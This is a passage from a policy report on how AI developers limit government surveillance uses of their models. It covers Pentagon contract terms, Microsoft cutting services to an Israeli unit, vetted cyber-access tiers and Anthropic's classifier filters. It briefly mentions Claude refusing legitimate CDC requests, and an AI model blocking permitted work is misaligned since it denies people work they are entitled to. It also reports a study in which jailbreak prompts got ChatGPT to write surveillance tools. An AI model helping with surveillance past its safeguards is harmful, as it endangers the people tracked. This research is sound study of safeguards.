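| Analysing messages collected under Section 702, including Americans' replies | Foreign intelligence | Acceptable for the NSA |
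| Profiling people in other countries | Foreign intelligence | Outside the ban |

The talks seem to have failed over the second row. According to press reports quoted by Restore the Fourth, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. Agencies do not count buying such data as surveillance because nobody is compelled to hand it over. The US Special Operations Command, for example, bought location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

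The third row is more surprising because, according to the same reports, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. Restore the Fourth suggests that the company may not have understood that this material includes Americans' messages with foreign targets. The group also argues that an analyst could avoid having to log and justify a search by typing a prompt instead.

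The group overstates that point. Such a prompt would still count as a query, though one that names no American might escape the extra rules on US-person queries. Anthropic had a reason to draw the line where it did, since a court reviews the Section 702 program but not purchases. But the line left the company relying on the rules that the FBI's filter tools had bypassed.

The meaning of "domestic" can also narrow. Just Security notes that the administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organisations, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe. An American group with a slight connection to one of them could become a foreign intelligence subject, even if the government was really interested in its activity at home.

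"Mass" is the vaguest word in these terms. Suppose an analyst asks a model which people near a university seem likely to join Saturday's march, and the model reads purchased records on two million people and returns twelve names. The Pentagon could call this an inquiry into twelve people, while a privacy lawyer would count all two million, as Germany's Constitutional Court did when it treated automated analysis as a separate intrusion. If a ban doesn't specify which number matters, the customer can decide.

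### People outside the United States

None of these terms would protect people outside the United States. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, points out that even Anthropic objected only to surveillance inside the United States. Irion traces this to American constitutional law, which protects communications at home but does not limit the interception of foreigners' communications abroad. The companies copied that distinction into their contracts.

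A supplier could set a limit on surveillance that covers everyone, including foreigners abroad. Germany's 2020 judgment on the BND held that the constitution also protects foreigners abroad from the service's surveillance, so a foreign intelligence agency can operate under such a limit. Irion prefers binding international rules to better contracts and wants the EU to demand the same safeguards for its citizens as Americans have. Neither seems likely soon, since most international agreements exempt national security.

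### The rules beside the contracts

If contracts permit anything lawful, the government's own rules on AI matter more. In 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI with a framework that forbade agencies to use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Just Security considered it an important step but criticized it for giving agencies too much discretion and relying almost entirely on internal oversight.

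President Trump rescinded both documents on June 5, 2026, and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The new memorandum requires the use of AI for national security to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law, but leaves it to a policy framework due in September 2026 to explain how agencies should ensure this. Before that deadline, Just Security judged the existing rules far from adequate.

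The replacement shows how easily a president can change such rules. The companies that accepted "lawful operational use" in May did so while the Biden memorandum was in force. A month later, one presidential decision had removed it, which loosened the limits around their contracts without any change to the contracts themselves.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has enforced such a limit against a government customer. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Irion puts the number of calls in the millions. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the article, it commissioned a second review with outside lawyers.

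The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, because the company's privacy commitments barred them from reading the customer's files. The records supported parts of The Guardian's account, showing that Israel's defense ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands along with AI services. They could not show what the recordings contained or how analysts used them, which journalists had learned from leaked documents and from people who knew the project.

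On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, explaining that it does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country. This limit protected people who were neither American nor Israeli citizens, whom Anthropic's ban would not have covered. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, so it treated the customer's defensive work separately from its surveillance.

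The decision had less effect on the surveillance itself. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's European servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Stopping the service protected the people recorded only to the extent that no other company would store the recordings.

### What a developer can see and do

Microsoft could examine storage records because the service ran on its own machines. Anthropic has much less information to examine. After it delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

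If an analyst asked Claude Gov who was likely to join the march, Anthropic could learn of it only from a leak, a whistleblower or the government itself. Even asking questions is risky. When an Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor on Claude's use in an operation, Michael cited the remark as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

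A better arrangement would have an inspector general with the right clearance compare the risk scores with the prompts and report how often analysts had used the model on Americans' data, without showing the developer anything classified. No such check appears in the public accounts of the contracts. Without one, the clause has the same problem as the use limits in the cyber threat sharing law, which auditors could not test because nobody recorded how agencies used the data.

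A developer that discovered a breach would have few remedies. It could withhold the next model, since a new version of Claude replaces the old one completely rather than updating it, but the copy already on the classified network would keep running.

Irion argues that only limits built into the model would reliably deter misuse, and doubts that companies would accept the loss of business. Such limits can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode against the company.

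The September ruling makes this route riskier. The majority upheld the designation because the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would build its own policy into the model. A refusal should be easier to defend if the contract specifies it and the customer can test it before deployment, since the fear the judges described was about work that the department considered "contractually authorized". But a customer that wants no restrictions would not sign such a contract.

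The threat to leave is weak too. Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and within three months eight companies had agreed to supply the classified networks. When Sandvine left Pakistan, Geedge similarly took its place. Leaving can also cost a company far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic estimated that the blacklist could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Other developers can weigh similar losses before they object.

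### Whether companies should have this power

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) made the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objecting that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters in court included former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

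The objection also has force in other cases. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over a company's usage policy. A developer with different politics might forbid border agencies to use its models, or refuse to help the NSA warn hospitals about hackers. The terms are also private and negotiable. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the talks, and the public found out which ones were left only because the talks failed.

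But a refusal is not a veto when the customer can sign with another supplier. Suppliers in other fields also decline work they consider unsafe, and Anthropic based part of its case on how its models behave, which it knows better than the Pentagon does. The veto argument is stronger if one developer's model is far ahead of the rest, because its refusal could deny the government something it could not buy elsewhere.

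Because Anthropic refused and the negotiations leaked, the public learned that the Pentagon wanted AI to analyse commercial data about Americans, and members of Congress could object. Unlike a supplier, Congress can also define domestic surveillance in a statute that covers purchased data and binds every agency, whichever company's model the agency uses.

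## Restricted access to AI models built for cyber defense

A developer can do little about misuse once its model runs on a customer's own network. A developer that keeps control of the model can choose its users, filter their requests, watch for misuse and cut people off. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined these controls into access programs, which give a powerful model only to vetted users for stated tasks. The controls mainly address attacks on computers, and they would do much less to stop a security team from using the same model to study the people in its logs.

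### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic started its program on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

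Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, secure devices and attempt authorised break-ins. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details, which fixed the details on record without revealing them. Frankle and colleagues proposed the same technique for secret court orders.

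Most of this work uses code rather than records of people. When a browser maker scans its browser for flaws, the model reads source code, which doesn't show who visited a protest's website. But partners also hold other data. Palo Alto Networks, one of the eleven partners, advertised access to a sample of global flow records in 2021. Nothing suggests that it has run Mythos on them, but Anthropic's announcement listed expected tasks without restricting what data the partners could give the model.

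Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the program's first partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the government raised concerns about security and computing capacity. The article also mentions a breach of the restricted access, though details of the breach remain unclear.

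### How the filters on Fable 5 work

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Mythos 5 has some of its safeguards lifted. A request to Fable 5 goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the request for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one.
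2. If a classifier flags the request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice of the switch.
3. Anthropic keeps the request and the answer for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

The hacking filter is broad, covering the building of exploits, malware and attack tools. Anthropic warns security workers to expect frequent switches to the weaker model. Across all users, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any filter.

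An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests to plan a cyberattack, develop an exploit or evade defenses, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Fable 5 complied with none of them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on everything, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These are strong results, but they cover only requests to attack computers and don't show how Fable 5 handles requests to analyse people's data.

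The stored traffic is sensitive too. A security team that pastes a week of logs into Mythos 5 also gives Anthropic a copy. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Deletion protects users even if the company later abandons its other promises. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in their own storage, where automated monitoring would check it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

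### Who gets past the filters

Since October 6, vetted security workers have been able to apply for three levels of weaker filters, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Glasswing partners are moving to the highest level.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
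| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies give their business registration number. A Red Team applicant must also confirm that it runs background checks, and must supply evidence of its work, such as staff certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government, and aims to decide on Defense applications within two days.

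Vetting establishes who the users are and what they say they will do. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the recipient to the uses described in the application and warned that the company could withdraw access for anything else. This restriction resembles the purpose labels that Byun and colleagues proposed for databases, and both depend on someone noticing when the real use differs from the stated one.

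At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. This list does not include surveillance, but the company's general usage policy still applies. According to Gizmodo, that policy forbids customers to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". Gizmodo also reports that this clause frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

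Governments can negotiate an exception. Under a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out*, Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Governments, which have the most data about people, are therefore the customers most likely to have different rules.

OpenAI also restricts its models' strongest cyber abilities to vetted defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated high-capability for cybersecurity and the first it had trained directly to find software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes OpenAI's trusted-access program as part of a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

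### The university log under these controls

Suppose the university's security team joins at the Defense level and gives the model the log of devices and sites from the earlier example. The table applies Anthropic's published rules to three requests.

| Request | Hacking filter | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Find devices that contact a rare site at regular intervals | Lets it through | Allows it |
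| Write malware to take over laptop-322 | Should block it | Forbids it |
| List everyone who opened the march site, with names | Has no category for it | Appears to forbid it |

The third request would probably reach the model. The model might refuse because of its training, but the request alone doesn't show whether the team is tracing malware or watching protesters.

Anthropic's monitoring might also miss a request for a list of a website's visitors, because it doesn't look like an attack. The company says it requires vetted users to let it keep their data so that it can detect "cyber misuse". Some customers have an exemption that lets them use the program without Anthropic keeping any data.

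Sending the request to a weaker model would not help much. This works for hacking because older models are much worse at it. Picking names out of a log is easier, and in experiments by Ko and colleagues, models more than a year old could already link people across datasets.

Developers can still catch surveillance if they monitor for it. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media. The users' purpose was unusually clear because they had written sales pitches saying the results would go to the Chinese authorities.

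### The NSA as a customer

The NSA defends military networks and also spies on foreign ones, so it can use the same model for either job. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was one of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview that Anthropic did not name, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted the company over its contract terms. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks and doesn't collect foreign intelligence, had no access.

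Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* summarises what The New York Times learned from current and former officials about the NSA's experiments with Mythos. The agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and evaluating whether the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Nobody has reported that it broke into those networks with the model's help, but weaknesses in foreign networks are useful mainly for breaking into them.

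In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security. Fortune (2026) reports that the government first banned foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Anthropic's two new models. Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12.

Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that some NSA analysts had been told they would lose Mythos 5, but that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency's red teams, which try to break into its own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing. The administration relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment"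 with American interests.

The episode shows that even an intelligence agency can lose access to a model that someone else controls. But the NSA was cut off by a trade restriction, and no public report suggests that anyone had objected to how it used the model.

### The NSA as a tester

The NSA also helps decide which models the government examines. An executive order of June 2 told the heads of the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The NSA's director decides, after consulting other offices, which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

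Developers may never learn their results. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that a company that declines the program can still be labeled based on a test it can't see or contest (post quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Budd's letter also raised reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had received instructions to stop publishing its findings, which would reduce the public evidence on these models as the secret evidence grows.

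The test measures hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at finding flaws would not qualify for early review by being excellent at naming the people in a log. The White House has also left out open-weight models.

The role gives the NSA an early look at products it also wants to use. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were involved. "Access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing a model for security.

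In September David Imbordino, who leads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, described what such models might do with the data the agency collects, saying it was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) notes that the directorate handles both intelligence collection and cyber defense. A tool it adopted to find hackers could therefore reach analysts in the same directorate who have other targets.

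The public evidence is much stronger for some uses than for others.

| Use by the NSA | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American military networks with Mythos | Officials who spoke to The New York Times | Reported, experimental |
| Evaluating whether Mythos can find weaknesses in foreign networks | The same officials | Reported, experimental |
| Sorting through large stores of collected data with AI | Imbordino's remarks | Under consideration |
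| Analysing Americans' records with Mythos | None | Possible, but not reported |

Kosiba said the NSA has used AI in various forms for decades, so some automated sorting is older than these models. Kosiba also promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency follows surveillance law. Such checks can fail when software does not record a search, as happened with the FBI's filter tools. The rules are also still unclear on when a question to a model counts as a search for an American.

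### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

Developers publish detailed results on hacking requests but much less on surveillance. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, published in October, Hussain (2026) sent 110 surveillance requests to the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, in new sessions and without logging in.

Half of the requests were plain instructions, such as to write code that looks up the owners of a list of phone numbers. If ChatGPT refused one, Hussain put a standard jailbreak text in front of it and tried again. The other half always included that text and added a trick, such as presenting the task as fiction or as an official exercise.

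Hussain read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantial help, whether it mentioned law, policy or ethics, whether it suggested a lawful or more private alternative, and whether it refused but still supplied something harmful.

| Requests | Substantial help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, first attempt | 33 of 55 | 60.0% |
| Plain, including the second attempt | 41 of 55 | 74.5% |
| Jailbreak | 40 of 55 | 72.7% |

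ChatGPT helped most often when a request combined several kinds of surveillance, such as cameras linked to a biometric database (11 of 12 cases). It helped least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18 cases). Of the 40 answers to successful jailbreak requests, 35 contained neither a warning nor an alternative.

When Hussain presented one request as a hacking competition challenge, ChatGPT wrote a program close to the university example. It captures the domain lookups on a local network, sorts the sites into categories and profiles each device's browsing. Another program, written for a supposed science fiction story, flagged messages about forming a union and alerted managers. In a few cases ChatGPT refused the full request but supplied code for a narrower version, such as a tool that logs text messages. Two automated scoring systems that other researchers use rated these answers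 harmless or nearly so, which suggests that counting refusals can miss some of the help a model gives.

The percentages describe these 110 requests and cannot show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the set by trial and error and kept the kinds of jailbreak that had worked in a pilot. One person coded the answers, although two AI judges agreed with that person 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. OpenAI no longer tells web users which model version they are using, so nobody can repeat the test on the same one. Hussain also did not measure how much more ChatGPT helped than a web search would have. A skilled engineer could have built most of these tools anyway, and the help probably matters most to less skilled people.

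Two other tests from 2026 measure some of the same behavior. SocialHarmBench contains 585 requests in seven areas, including surveillance, and scores the answers automatically. It leaves out requests that could be innocent, which makes the results easier to interpret but excludes many tasks that a security team might request. The Dictatorship Eval tests whether models help with authoritarian requests, including mass surveillance, when the request is hidden inside a coding task. This is closer to how an agency might build a surveillance system, by requesting one ordinary-looking piece at a time.

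None of these tests involves questioning a model about the people in a real security log. The closest evidence is still the work by Ko and colleagues, in which models named individuals during ordinary analysis. Developers could run such a test on their vetted versions and publish the result alongside their hacking scores.

### Finding flaws and profiling people

In testimony to Congress in June, Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that a niche model that looks for flaws in critical infrastructure poses less risk to privacy than a general-purpose model that compiles everything known about citizens (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). A general-purpose model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to the mosque's website, reactions to its posts and the location of the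 person's phone during services.

The distinction is useful, but the strongest cyber models fall on both sides of it. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason. The company could not simply remove the model's ability to interpret logs or messages and expect it to stay as good at security. The same product could serve both the NSA official who wanted help with data and the red team that wanted help with break-ins.

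Finding flaws can also harm privacy. Guariglia points out that the NSA kept a flaw known as EternalBlue secret to use it for surveillance, and that hostile actors later found and exploited it. A model that only finds flaws could help an agency break into more phones, although this surveillance would probably expose selected targets rather than whole populations. Guariglia wants the government to report flaws so that companies can fix them, and argues that secrecy is becoming less useful because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

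### Narrowing the model, the data or the user's rights

The most direct protection would be a model that is good at security and bad at everything else, but the link between hacking skill and general skill makes this unlikely for the best models. Restricting one model also leaves the others available. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, is building systems that can swap between models from any vendor, even Chinese open-source ones if its operators want them. Since profiling people takes less ability than finding an unknown flaw, an agency refused by one developer could switch to another's model without losing much.

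Anthropic already limits what some users can do with its Mythos model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from letting people question a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a set kind of output. In Claude Security, the company's code scanning product, a customer selects its own code, and Mythos returns each flaw with its type, severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos anything else. Other companies can apply to build similar products, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept ones that let customers write their own prompts.

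This would stop the question about the march if the university had only a code scanner. It works less well for products that read logs, because the vendor decides what counts as an alert. A product that flags infected laptops needs to return only a device code, but one that flags "insider threats" identifies a person, and the vendor could define the threat to include looking at a protest site. Attested computing could show the university that it was running an approved version, but someone would still have to check how that version defines a threat before approving it.

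Limiting the data a model can access protects people regardless of which model the customer uses. A team that scans code does not need to connect the model to its logs. A team investigating a break-in could give the model only the records of the affected machines, with owners' names replaced by codes, and add more only when the evidence leads there. This would slow some investigations and would not suit the search for unfamiliar attacks.

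Fixed outputs are probably enough for code scanning, and they hinder defenders little. For log analysis, limits on data would be more durable than limits on the model or the user, because a new vendor or contract would not remove them. A developer can encourage such limits through its product design, but it cannot impose them on a customer that already holds the data. The NSA is such a customer, so its own search rules, and the court that reviews some of them, matter more than anything in an access program.
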